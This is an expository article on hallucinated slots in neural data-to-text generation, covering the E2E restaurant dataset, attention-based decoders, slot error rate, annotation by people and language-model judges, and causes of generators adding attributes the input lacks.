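# Hallucinated slots in neural text generation and constrained decoding as a remedy

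## From a list of attributes to a sentence

Data-to-text generation turns structured data, such as a database record or a table, into sentences. Many dialogue systems depend on it. When a user asks for somewhere to eat, for example, the program looks up a restaurant, and a component called the generator puts the record into words. Since the mid-2010s, the generator has usually been a neural network that learns from pairs of records and human-written sentences. Its output is fluent but occasionally mentions something the record does not contain, such as a low price range for a coffee shop whose prices nobody entered. Researchers call this hallucination. One group of remedies, constrained decoding, blocks certain continuations while the network is producing the sentence.

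### The restaurant task

The structured input to the generator is its meaning representation, or MR. For a restaurant it is a set of slots (named attributes), each with a value:

> name[Blue Spice], food[Italian], priceRange[moderate], area[riverside], near[Rainbow Vegetarian Café]

This MR is an illustration, but its format comes from the E2E ("end-to-end") dataset, which Novikova, Dušek and Rieser introduced in *The E2E Dataset* (2017). The dataset has eight attributes: the five above, plus the type of venue, the customer rating and whether the place is family-friendly. Crowd workers wrote the texts. For a fifth of the data, they saw the MR as icons on a city map instead of a list, because a trial had shown that pictures led to more natural wording. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports 51,426 pairs of MR and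 text, covering 6,039 MRs with an average of 5.74 slots and about eight texts each.

The data has no labels showing which words express which slot, so a generator has to learn this from the pairs of attribute lists and texts alone. The wording varies a good deal. For a restaurant with priceRange[less than £20], one worker wrote "at a low cost" and another "perfect on the wallet". The values are also inconsistent. The six price ranges in the corrected *E2E Refined Dataset* (2022) include both "cheap" and "less than £20".

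Here are four sentences that a generator might produce for the Blue Spice MR.

| Output | Compared with the MR |
|---|---|
| Blue Spice serves moderately priced Italian food in the riverside area, near Rainbow Vegetarian Café. | Faithful |
| Blue Spice serves moderately priced Italian food in the riverside area, near Rainbow Vegetarian Café, and is family-friendly. | Hallucinated slot: the MR has no familyFriendly |
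| Blue Spice serves Italian food in the riverside area, near Rainbow Vegetarian Café. | Omission: the price range is missing |
| Blue Spice serves moderately priced French food in the riverside area, near Rainbow Vegetarian Café. | Wrong value: French instead of Italian |

All four are good English, and a reader without the MR could not pick out the faithful one. The first also avoids calling Blue Spice a restaurant, which would add a slot, since the MR does not give the type of venue. The human-written E2E texts often make this addition, and most readers would accept it, but it still counts in a strict comparison with the input.

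Real systems make the same errors. In 2017 the dataset's creators used it for a shared task, the E2E NLG Challenge, which drew 62 systems from 17 institutions. One test MR described a coffee shop named Cotto near The Bakers and gave no other information. The organisers' baseline, TGen, wrote that Cotto had a low price range. Another system turned the coffee shop into a pub, and a third called it "a place". A crowd worker who ranked the outputs gave 100 points to a correct sentence and 85 each to the one with the invented price range and the one with "a place". This is only one person's rating, but it suggests that a hallucination can look minor even to someone who can see the MR. Dušek and colleagues found that missing information was more common than added information across the systems, but they still considered additions a serious problem for task-based dialogue.

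### How the network writes the sentence

Twelve of the challenge's 20 main entries were sequence-to-sequence models, networks that map one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to another. A simple example of such a model is TGen, which Dušek and Jurčíček (2016) had presented in *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*.

The first step flattens the MR into a sequence. Each slot becomes three tokens: the type of act (here "inform", because the system is giving information), the slot and the value. The Blue Spice MR becomes fifteen tokens, beginning "inform, name, NAME, inform, food, Italian". NAME is a placeholder that the program later replaces with the real name.

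An encoder then turns the tokens into vectors. It is a recurrent network, which processes the sequence one token at a time. At position *j* it combines the current token with the previous state to give a new state $h_j$. After fifteen tokens there are fifteen states, each a list of numbers that represents a token together with what came before it.

A second recurrent network, the decoder, produces the sentence one token at a time. Early versions passed it a single vector that had to hold the whole input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced that vector with attention, which builds a fresh summary of the input for every output word. At output step *t*, a small network *a* compares the decoder's previous state $s_{t-1}$ with each encoder state and returns a score $e_{tj}$. The scores become weights, and the weights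 give an average of the encoder states, the context vector $c_t$:

$$e_{tj}=a(s_{t-1},h_j),\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(e_{tj})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(e_{tk})},\qquad c_t=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{tj}h_j$$

Suppose the decoder has generated "Blue Spice serves moderately priced". The scores for the input tokens "Italian", "moderate" and "riverside" are 3, 1 and 0, and the rest are low enough to ignore. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the context vector consists mostly of the state for "Italian".

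The attention weights add up to one for each output word, but the total weight a slot receives across the sentence is not fixed. As Dušek and colleagues point out, training does not explicitly teach a basic attention model to attend to every slot exactly once, so the model can skip a slot or mention it twice.

Next comes the choice of word. The decoder joins its current state $s_t$ to the context vector and multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W$. This gives one number $z_{t,w}$ for every word *w* in the output vocabulary *V*. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

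$$z_t=[s_t;c_t]\,W,\qquad p(y_t=w\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},x)=\frac{\exp(z_{t,w})}{\sum_{v\in V}\exp(z_{t,v})}$$

Here *x* is the MR and $y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}$ are the words so far. If the only possible next words were "Italian", "French" and "cheap", with scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

*V* is the same for every MR. It holds the words of the whole training set, and the E2E texts contain 2,780 distinct tokens. Because the exponential function is never zero, each of those tokens has a nonzero probability at every step. An MR without a familyFriendly slot can therefore make "family-friendly" unlikely, through $s_t$ and $c_t$, but cannot rule it out.

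The simplest way to generate the sentence is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word, feeds it back into the decoder, and repeats until the network produces an end marker. This can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose that after "Blue Spice" the word "is" has probability 0.5 and "serves" has 0.4, but the most probable word after "is" has 0.6, while "Italian" after "serves" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "is" and gets a two-word continuation with probability 0.30, although "serves Italian" has 0.36. Beam search avoids some of these mistakes by keeping several partial sentences. At each step it extends all of them by one word and keeps the few with the highest probability.

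A more probable sentence is not necessarily more faithful to the input. Dušek and Jurčíček tested TGen on BAGEL, an older and much smaller restaurant dataset, and counted semantic errors by hand in 42 outputs. They found 37 errors with greedy decoding and 32 with beam search using 100 candidates. Beam search also raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written texts, from 52.5 to 55.8. Both methods wrote that a French restaurant on the riverside "serves italian food". That error came from the network, which gave the wrong sentence a high probability, rather than from the search.

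### The same task with a large language model

A large language model can do this job without any training on restaurant data. The user puts an instruction and the MR into the prompt, often with an example MR and its sentence, and the model continues the text. There is usually no separate encoder. The MR's tokens come before the output in the same sequence, and many layers of attention connect each new token to all the earlier ones. The last step is still a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which now often has more than a hundred thousand tokens.

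Including an example in the prompt can help. In *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, Vázquez and Torres (2026) added one to each input of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, both in training and in use. Across four dialogue datasets, the gain was clearest for complex tasks and for small, varied datasets. The model also improved in domains it had not trained on.

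Current models need less help. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) describes their results on structured data as strong without task-specific training, though it lists faithfulness among the central challenges. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models sets of one to nine facts, each in the form subject, predicate, object, and asked them to express each set in one or a few sentences. Another language model, Kimi K3, graded the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5. In English, the two models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 4.97 and the three smallest averaged 4.70.

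It is less clear how often the large models still hallucinate. Across all four languages in the study, Kimi K3 flagged unsupported information in under 1% of their outputs. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, flagged it in between 3% and 11% of the same outputs, depending on whether the model had taken the input for fact or fiction. Kimi's grades agreed much better with those of human annotators, so the lower figure is probably more accurate. But Kochelka and colleagues treat both judges' error labels as less stable than their overall grades.

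### Faithful to the input, or true of the world

A sentence can say something its input doesn't support and still be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a news summary faithful if the article supports everything in it, and factual if what it states is correct. One system added the year 2016 to a summary about the London mayoral election, and the year was correct but did not appear in the article. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and were willing to accept such additions in a summary. However, more than 90% of the additions that had no basis in the article were wrong.

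Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopt the same distinction in their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They illustrate hallucination in dialogue with an MR for the Pickwick Hotel that gives a moderate price range. An output that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the input, while one that places it in San Diego goes beyond the input, even if the hotel really is there.

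With E2E data, it hardly matters whether a sentence is true of the real world. In the examples its creators published, Loch Fyne serves French food in one MR and Japanese food in another, so a sentence about Loch Fyne can be checked only against the MR it was written for.

The two standards can conflict when the data describe the real world. Kochelka and colleagues created such conflicts by swapping entities in true Czech and Slovak facts to make them false, then told the models to use only the given data and to preserve every value exactly. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is the correct year but unfaithful to the input. Such corrections were uncommon. On matched inputs, the false facts lowered the average faithfulness grade by only 0.05 points out of 5.

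In a task-oriented dialogue system, one that helps a user book a table or find a train, there are good reasons to want 2013 in that sentence, though it may seem perverse. The operator updates the database when Blue Spice changes its menu or raises its prices, while what the model learned about the restaurant may be years old. If the record is wrong, the operator can correct it in one place. The operator loses that control if the generator overrides some records and not others, because nobody can tell from the database what users have heard. Hallucinated slots also usually don't correct anything. When the MR has no familyFriendly slot, the system has no information about whether the restaurant suits families, and a parent who turns up with two children is relying on a guess.

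The problem is clearest when the database returns nothing usable. In *When the Database Fails*, Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026) tested six open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on simulated database failures, using requests from MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues about hotels, restaurants and transport. With no special instructions, the models invented results in 34% of cases where the search came back empty, 40% where the database reported an error, and 48% where it returned records of the wrong kind. (The paper's headline figure of 30.5% is lower because it includes cases where the database worked.) A prompt that explained what to do in each situation and forbade made-up venues and booking details reduced these rates to 26%, 14% and 21%. The models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, and an automatic pattern search counted the inventions, so the figures do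 not carry over to the best current systems. They do show that models can still invent a good deal when explicitly told not to.

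## Measuring how often a text states attributes the input lacks

For texts generated from slots and values, the usual measure of faithfulness is the slot error rate, or SER. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, calculate it as

$$\mathrm{SER}=\frac{\text{added slots}+\text{missing slots}+\text{slots with a wrong value}}{\text{slots in the MR}}$$

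The Blue Spice MR has five slots: the name, Italian food, a moderate price range, a riverside location and a nearby café. Suppose a generator turns it into this:

> Blue Spice serves French food in the riverside area, near Rainbow Vegetarian Café, and has a high customer rating.

The name, the area and the café are right. The food has the wrong value, the price range is missing, and the output adds a customer rating. With three errors and five input slots, the slot error rate (SER) is 60%. For a whole test set, an evaluator divides the total number of errors in the outputs by the total number of slots in the inputs.

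Slot error rate (SER) can exceed 100% because it counts added slots as errors but divides by only the number of slots in the input meaning representation (MR). A generator that invents two attributes for a one-slot MR has an SER of 200%.

### Why additions need their own count

The table shows what SER can hide. It gives Dušek and colleagues' results on the original E2E test set, averaged over five training runs. The reranker in the second row is a classifier that estimates how well each beam search candidate matches the MR, so that TGen can output the best match. SC-LSTM is a recurrent generator from 2015 with a built-in mechanism for choosing which slots to express.

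| System | Added | Missing | Wrong value | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranker | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
| TGen with reranker | 0.14% | 4.11% | 0.03% | 4.27% |
| SC-LSTM | 2.79% | 18.90% | 9.79% | 31.51% |

The reranker greatly lowered TGen's SER, but additions rose from 0.06% to 0.14%. The counts are small enough that this rise could be due to chance. Omissions make up nearly all of TGen's SER, so one can learn almost nothing about hallucinated slots from it.

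The 0.14% is also less negligible than it looks. The test MRs have 6.91 slots on average, so this means about one added slot per hundred outputs. TGen had few slots it could add, because the dataset has only eight and many test MRs contain all of them. The average MR lacks about 1.1 slots, and TGen stated roughly 0.9% of these absent slots, which is the more useful figure for assessing hallucination.

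Papers also differ in what they count. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (Juraska and Walker, 2021) counts missing, incorrect and repeated slots. An invented customer rating would not raise its SER, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

### Counting with a slot-matching script

Researchers rarely count the errors by hand. They write a script with a regular expression, a search pattern that allows for variations in wording, for each value of each slot. Some simplified patterns for restaurants might look like this, with a vertical bar for "or" and a question mark after anything optional:

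```
familyFriendly[no]     not (family|kid|child)[- ]friendly|adults? only
familyFriendly[yes]    (family|kid|child)[- ]friendly
priceRange[cheap]      cheap|low[- ](cost|priced?)
customerRating[high]   high (customer )?rating
```

The script first replaces proper names with placeholders. Otherwise a restaurant near Raja Indian Cuisine, one of the landmarks in the E2E data, would seem to serve Indian food. It then tries the patterns in order, with "not family-friendly" before "family-friendly" because the longer phrase contains the shorter one. The script lists the slots and values it finds in the text and compares them with the MR. To detect additions, it must try the patterns for all eight slots, not only those in the MR.

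Writing good patterns takes a lot of work. In *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation*, Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues (2018) started from the phrases that express each slot and added rules for currency symbols and words such as "cheap". They then extended the list with WordNet, a database of related words, so that "pasta" counts as a mention of Italian food. Juraska and Walker's later version took dozens of hours of work.

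Dušek and colleagues wrote their script to correct the MRs in the E2E training data, and checked it by hand. On 200 human-written texts, the script itself had an SER of 4.2% and made mistakes in 39 of them. On 400 outputs from TGen, it made only two mistakes.

Scripts do better on machine output because it is more repetitive. A neural generator tends to use the most common phrasings in its training data, which a script's author is likely to have covered. People use less predictable phrasings, such as "perfect on the wallet", and sometimes alter the values. One worker gave Cotto "a price range of £20" when the value in the MR was less than £20, and the script found no price range in the sentence.

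The script's two mistakes in 400 don't show how well it detects hallucinated slots, because the annotators found none in those outputs. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, later ran several checkers on annotated TGen outputs from the 2019 study. One was the 2018 aligner, which they describe as not designed to detect hallucination. It still separated the faithful outputs from the faulty ones without a mistake, so none of the faulty outputs can have had additions as their only error.

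When the script overlooks a mention, it reports a false omission if the MR has the slot and misses a hallucination if the MR lacks it. The script seems to overlook mentions more often than it detects ones that aren't there, at least in human writing. *E2E Refined Dataset* re-annotated the MRs that the script had corrected and found 4,475 attributes in the training texts that the corrected MRs lacked, but only 23 in the corrected MRs that the texts lacked. It also found 5,795 wrong values. In Dušek and Kasner's test on human-written texts, the script flagged every faulty text, but about 22% of its flags were false alarms. That is consistent with a script that mostly reports false omissions, but it doesn't show how many additions the script would miss in machine output by overlooking mentions.

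Juraska and Walker checked their aligner on the datasets E2E, MultiWOZ and ViGGO (texts about video games). Two annotators reviewed the errors it had reported in the outputs of one model per dataset and confirmed 100% of them on E2E, 95% on MultiWOZ and 97% on ViGGO. This check could not show how many errors the aligner had missed, so they also annotated samples of outputs from scratch. The E2E sample gave an SER of 3.91%, compared with the aligner's 3.98%, but it contained only 63 texts, so the margin of error was ±1.73 percentage points.

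Any list of patterns will miss some kinds of error. A script that checks eight slots misses a phrase such as "with full service", because service is not one of the eight. Negation can also cause errors. When the MR listed a game as not available on Steam, an online shop, and the output read "I really wish it was available on Steam", Juraska and Walker's aligner reported a wrong value. It is also hard to tell from patterns whether "family-friendly" describes the restaurant or the café next door. If the same patterns were used to build the generator's training input, the evaluator needs a second, independent check.

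Dušek and Kasner's own method uses a language inference model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, instead of patterns. They first turn each slot into a simple sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub". The method reports an omission if a slot's sentence does not follow from the output, and a hallucination if the output does not follow from all the sentences together. The second check can catch "with full service". The method classified 97.8% of TGen's outputs correctly, against 99.5% for the script. On human-written texts, its accuracy fell to 70% and the script's to 88.5%.

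### Why BLEU does not measure faithfulness

BLEU takes even less work to apply, since it needs only human-written reference texts. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share of those in the output that also occur in a reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is the faithful Blue Spice sentence, "Blue Spice serves moderately priced Italian food in the riverside area, near Rainbow Vegetarian Café." An output that copies it and adds "and is family-friendly" matches 15 of 18 single words, 14 of 17 pairs, 13 of 16 triples and 12 of 15 runs of four, for a BLEU of 82 out of 100. The paraphrase "Near Rainbow Vegetarian Café on the riverside, Blue Spice offers Italian dishes at moderate prices" contains everything in the MR and nothing else, but its BLEU is only 23. Having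 several references, as E2E does, would help the paraphrase, but the hallucination would still lower the score very little.

A real system can also score higher on BLEU while making more slot errors. When Juraska and Walker switched BART-base, fine-tuned on E2E, from greedy decoding to beam search, BLEU rose from 66.7 to 67.0, but the slot error rate (SER) also rose, from 1.97% to 3.39%.

BLEU is also a poor guide to human opinion. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found that a wide range of automatic metrics only weakly reflected people's judgements of data-driven generators. A companion paper, *Data-driven Natural Language Generation* (2017), put the rank correlation at 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLEU can still roughly indicate when a restriction on the decoder has made the wording odd.

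### Human annotation

When a text has no fixed list of slots to check, a person has to read it to find the errors. The simplest method, asking crowd workers to rate a text's accuracy, works badly. Dušek and Kasner report that the ratings in the E2E challenge overestimated the number of errors. On WebNLG, a dataset of texts written from facts, they examined 100 cases where the crowd's rating disagreed with their inference model and judged the crowd wrong in 42, partly because people gave accurate texts low marks for bad grammar.

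A better method is to have annotators mark each error. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked three people to do this for 21 computer-generated basketball reports, averaging 289 words. The annotators underlined each mistake, chose a category (such as wrong number or wrong name), and supplied a correction. To qualify, they first had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test text. Of the 18 crowd workers who attempted the test, ten made no effort and four more failed.

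The three annotators found 418 errors and agreed well on their categories, with a kappa of 0.79 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). But for 117 of the errors, one of the three had marked nothing, usually because that person had missed the error. A single annotator would therefore have undercounted. Each report cost about $30 to annotate and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

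Thomson and Reiter had annotators check the reports against the real world. To measure hallucinated slots, an evaluator would need to change their instructions in one way, so that annotators check against the meaning representation (MR) instead.

Agreement drops when annotators must mark the exact words. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. It used F1, which here ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the marked passages overlap more and have the same category. Seven of the researchers, working from shared guidelines, reached only 0.44 with one another on 12 texts. Six language models scored between 0.18 and 0.33 against crowd workers, and the best model agreed with the workers about as much as the workers agreed with one another. Matching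 the workers doesn't make a model reliable, though. When the researchers reviewed samples of data-to-text annotations, they judged 45% of the human ones and 48% of the models' fully correct.

Other tasks give similar results. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), agreement between two people was between 0.11 and 0.20 on the same kind of measure. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement between people on where the translation errors were was at most 0.51, and the models usually agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

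An error rate does not require agreement on exact positions, because two annotators can underline different words and still agree that a sentence contains an invented price. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three annotators agreed closely on how whole systems compared, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.90. They were also reliable on incorrect facts, but their agreement on "misleading" statements was close to zero. This gives evaluators a reason to check whether the MR supports a statement and leave vaguer faults out of the count.

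### Language models as judges

A language model can do the same checking for far less money. Kasner and colleagues estimate that annotating 1,000 texts costs about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, a model from early 2025. The evaluator usually splits the text into claims and checks whether the source supports each one. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test.

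Rates of agreement between judges and people need careful reading, because most claims are faithful. *EJAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for disputes about data centres, compared two model judges with human labels on 185 claims. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 90.0% of the time and the much newer GPT-6 Astra 85.1%, while the humans agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. Only 9.5% of the human labels were "unsupported", so a judge that approved every claim would have scored 90.5%, and GPT-4o's score therefore does not show that it judges better than a person. The two models also gave very different error rates, with GPT-4o flagging 3.8% of the claims and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%.

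A judge's mistakes distort the measured rate more when hallucinated slots are rare. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best of the judges tested on summaries disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, and 10 of 1,000 outputs contain a hallucinated slot. It will flag nine of those ten and also 99 of the 990 faithful outputs, giving a reported rate of 10.8% when the true rate is 1%. The raw count is therefore a very poor estimate of the true rate, though the judge may still be useful for finding candidates for a person to check.

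Newer judges do better on data-to-text but are still far from perfect. Kochelka and colleagues compared five judging set-ups with their own faithfulness grades, using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more. On the 540 outputs they had used to refine the judging prompt, Claude Opus 5 had the highest agreement (0.78), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort (0.74) and Kimi K3 (0.71). They then froze the prompt and graded 108 new outputs. Kimi K3 stayed at 0.71, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, the judge they had refined the prompt on, fell from 0.56 to 0.35, and relying on it would have changed one of the study's findings.

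### A checking protocol

Measuring a low error rate takes a large sample. If an annotator reads 100 outputs and finds no additions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of outputs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. To have an 80% chance of telling a system with a 1% rate from one with a 2% rate, an evaluator needs about 2,300 outputs from each. Evaluators usually need a script or a judge model to check samples this large, with people reviewing part of its work.

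A check of the script or judge should cover outputs it has passed as well as ones it has flagged. If invented attributes are rare, even a few hundred passed outputs may contain none, as happened with TGen. The evaluator can instead insert invented attributes, in varied wording, into faithful outputs and count how many the script or judge finds. This tests only the script or judge, so the error rate of the generated text still has to be estimated from a random sample of unaltered outputs.

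Annotators should not know which system wrote a text or what the automatic checker decided. At least two people should label some of the same outputs, so that the evaluator can report their agreement. Evaluators should also withhold such information from a model judge. When Kochelka and colleagues told DeepSeek whether each input was factual, altered or fictional, it gave higher grades and agreed less with the human labels. Repeating the judging is also useful, because an identical second run changed 9% of Kimi's grades and 11% of DeepSeek's.

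An evaluation counts added, missing and wrong-valued slots separately, and also counts the outputs with at least one addition. Statements outside the slot list, such as "with full service", need a separate count because a slot-matching script misses them.

Finally, the test inputs should differ from the training data and omit some slots that the generator could wrongly add. If an MR includes all eight slots, a restaurant generator can only add attributes outside that list. Short MRs and slot combinations absent from training are much harder. Dušek and colleagues ran the same TGen models, with the reranker, on a second E2E test set that had more varied MRs and no overlap with the training data they had prepared alongside it. Added slots rose from 0.14% to 0.40% of the slots in the input, while the overall SER fell slightly, from 4.27% to 4.05%.

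## Why generators state attributes the input lacks

The best way to stop a generator from adding slots depends on why it adds them. Researchers have studied several possible causes, including word patterns the network learned in training, attention to the wrong part of the input, training texts that don't match their inputs, and stored knowledge that contradicts the input. These causes overlap. For example, a network can learn faulty word patterns from training texts that don't match their inputs.

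### Word patterns that outweigh the input

When the decoder scores the next word, it is really adding two scores. Multiplying the joined vector $[s_t;c_t]$ by $W$ gives the same result as multiplying each half by its own part of the matrix:

$$z_t=s_tW_s+c_tW_c$$

The term $s_tW_s$ depends mainly on the words generated so far, and $c_tW_c$ depends mainly on the input. Suppose the MR describes Cotto as a coffee shop near The Bakers but gives no price range, and the decoder has generated "Cotto is a". The table gives made-up scores for three possible next words, first with a strong signal from the input and then with a weak one.

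| Next word | Score from words so far | Strong input score | Probability | Weak input score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| cheap | 2.0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.45 |
| pub | 1.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.27 |

If "cheap" often follows "is a" in the training texts, the words "is a" make the generator favour "cheap" regardless of what the meaning representation (MR) contains. When the input signal is too weak to override this preference, the generator can write "cheap" even though the MR lacks that attribute.

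The softmax accounts for only part of the problem in this example. It gives "cheap" some probability in both cases. With the strong signal, greedy decoding would never choose "cheap", but sampling from the softmax probabilities would choose it 11% of the time. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) replaces the softmax with a function that can give implausible words zero probability, and *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) extends the idea to sampling. This removes words that the network scores low, so it would not remove "cheap" in the weak case, where "cheap" has the highest score.

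Large language models can also follow a familiar pattern even when it conflicts with the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to get there too, but many models recommend walking, presumably because training texts so often pair short distances with walking. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong option of this kind, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

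In a separate test, the models had to choose between two similar scientists when one fact in the description ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts on their own, so missing knowledge can't explain all of the errors.

Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one when the familiar association is common enough in the training data. The proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of how such errors could arise. The questions were also designed as traps and require some reasoning. Error rates should be lower for putting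 an MR into words, which requires much less.

To test for this cause, one can compare the generator with a copy that never sees the input. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, did this to find unsupported words in training texts. She trained two networks of the same design on the same texts, one with the inputs and one without. Suppose a text calls someone "a french writer" and the input gives the profession but not the nationality. The network with the input expects "writer" after "a", so it gives "french" a very low probability. The network without the input has no such expectation and gives "french" a somewhat higher one. Fillippova's score for an input *x* and a text *y* is the share of words where this happens:

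$$hal_{LM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\hat y_t\neq y_t\ \text{and}\ p_{LM}(y_t)>p_{LM_x}(y_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the word that the network with the input would have produced, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Under greedy decoding, the score would always be zero for a generator's own output, because the chosen word and the written word are the same. One can instead compare the probability of the word that expresses the invented slot with and without the MR. If "cheap" has a probability of 0.45 with Cotto's MR and 0.50 with none, the input did not support it. With a large language model, one need not train a copy, since the same model can run on a prompt whose MR is blank or belongs to another restaurant. The comparison means little for words such as "is" and "a", which are probable without any input.

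Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next words, is a warning sign that is easier to compute. In the Cotto example it rises from 0.85 bits with the strong signal to 1.54 with the weak one. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) proposes that such uncertainty is a common theme in explanations of hallucination and studies the link in image captioning and data-to-text generation. But a choice between two faithful wordings, such as "moderately priced" and "mid-priced", also raises entropy, so an engineer can use high entropy to decide where to look but not to determine what went wrong.

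### Attention to the wrong part of the input

Attention may cause a weak input signal. If the context vector contains little information about the price range, the decoder has to choose a price word from patterns it learned in training.

Shen (2022), in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, describes an E2E example that first appeared in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation via Jointly Learning the Segmentation and Correspondence* (2020). The input described The Mill as a restaurant on the riverside with English food and moderate prices. An attention-based generator called it "a low - priced restaurant in the city centre that delivers take-away". The price and area are wrong, and the take-away service is an addition. Shen plotted the attention weights for the step that produced "low" and found them on slots other than the price range. Shen concluded that the decoder relied mostly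 on the language model's word patterns and not on the input.

Shen also built a generator that must choose one slot for each stretch of text and can attend only to that slot. In 120 E2E outputs, annotators found 15 wrong facts from the ordinary generator and none from the new one. On 140 outputs from WebNLG, which has many more kinds of attribute, the count fell from 43 to 26. This is better evidence than the plot, because Shen changed the attention and the errors fell. But the new generator also learned to divide its sentences into segments, so the change in attention may not explain the whole drop.

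Shen's explanation suggests that attention spread too thinly over the input leads to hallucination. In translation, however, attention is more concentrated when the output is hallucinated. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) measured this in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is weight times distance moved. With four input tokens, an even spread puts a weight of 0.25 on each, so moving all the weight to the first token takes 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 1.5. A larger distance from the even spread generally means more concentrated attention.

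One study compared attention in 324 hallucinated German-to-English translations and 2,882 correct ones. Attention was less evenly spread in the hallucinated translations, where its average distance from an even spread was 0.296 on the study's own scale, compared with 0.249 in the correct ones. It also moved less from one output word to the next (0.082 compared with 0.124). A decoder that is translating properly scans the source sentence, but in the worst hallucinations the decoder returned to the same source token at nearly every step.

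This signal works better for some types of error than others. A detector based on how often attention returned to the same token had an AUROC of 0.957 for translations with no connection to the source, 0.672 for translations that were only partly detached from it, and 0.508 for ones that repeated themselves. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

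On news summaries, a detector based on attention concentration averaged 57.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for a trained checker. The 57.4% figure overstates the detector's accuracy because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose its threshold on the same data they tested it on. Their explanation for the weak result is that a model may attend to the right words and still misrepresent them. Attention weights can't reveal that kind of error.

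Hallucinated slots are also harder to diagnose from attention than wrong values are. If a generator gets the price wrong, we can check whether it attended to the price range. But if it adds "family-friendly" to a meaning representation (MR) without that slot, the input contains nothing it should have attended to for that phrase, so no attention map could look correct.

There are also more general reasons not to treat an attention map as proof of a cause. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that the decoder computes the weights before it chooses the word. The map for "low" would have been the same if the decoder had chosen "moderate" at that step, so the map can't by itself explain why the decoder chose "low". Each encoder state also carries information from neighbouring tokens, so weight on the food slot may bring in information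 about the price.

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) changed the attention weights of a trained German-to-English translator one output word at a time, by shuffling them, making them equal, or removing the largest. In one sentence, the translator still wrote "accessible" after they moved its attention away from the German word for it. At least one of the changes left the output word the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. When they set all the weights to zero, no content words stayed the same.

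Slot values are mostly content words, so attention probably matters more for them than the main result suggests. This doesn't extend to omissions. The translator still produced its end marker in 94% of cases when its attention was changed, and Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to explain why a text stops too early.

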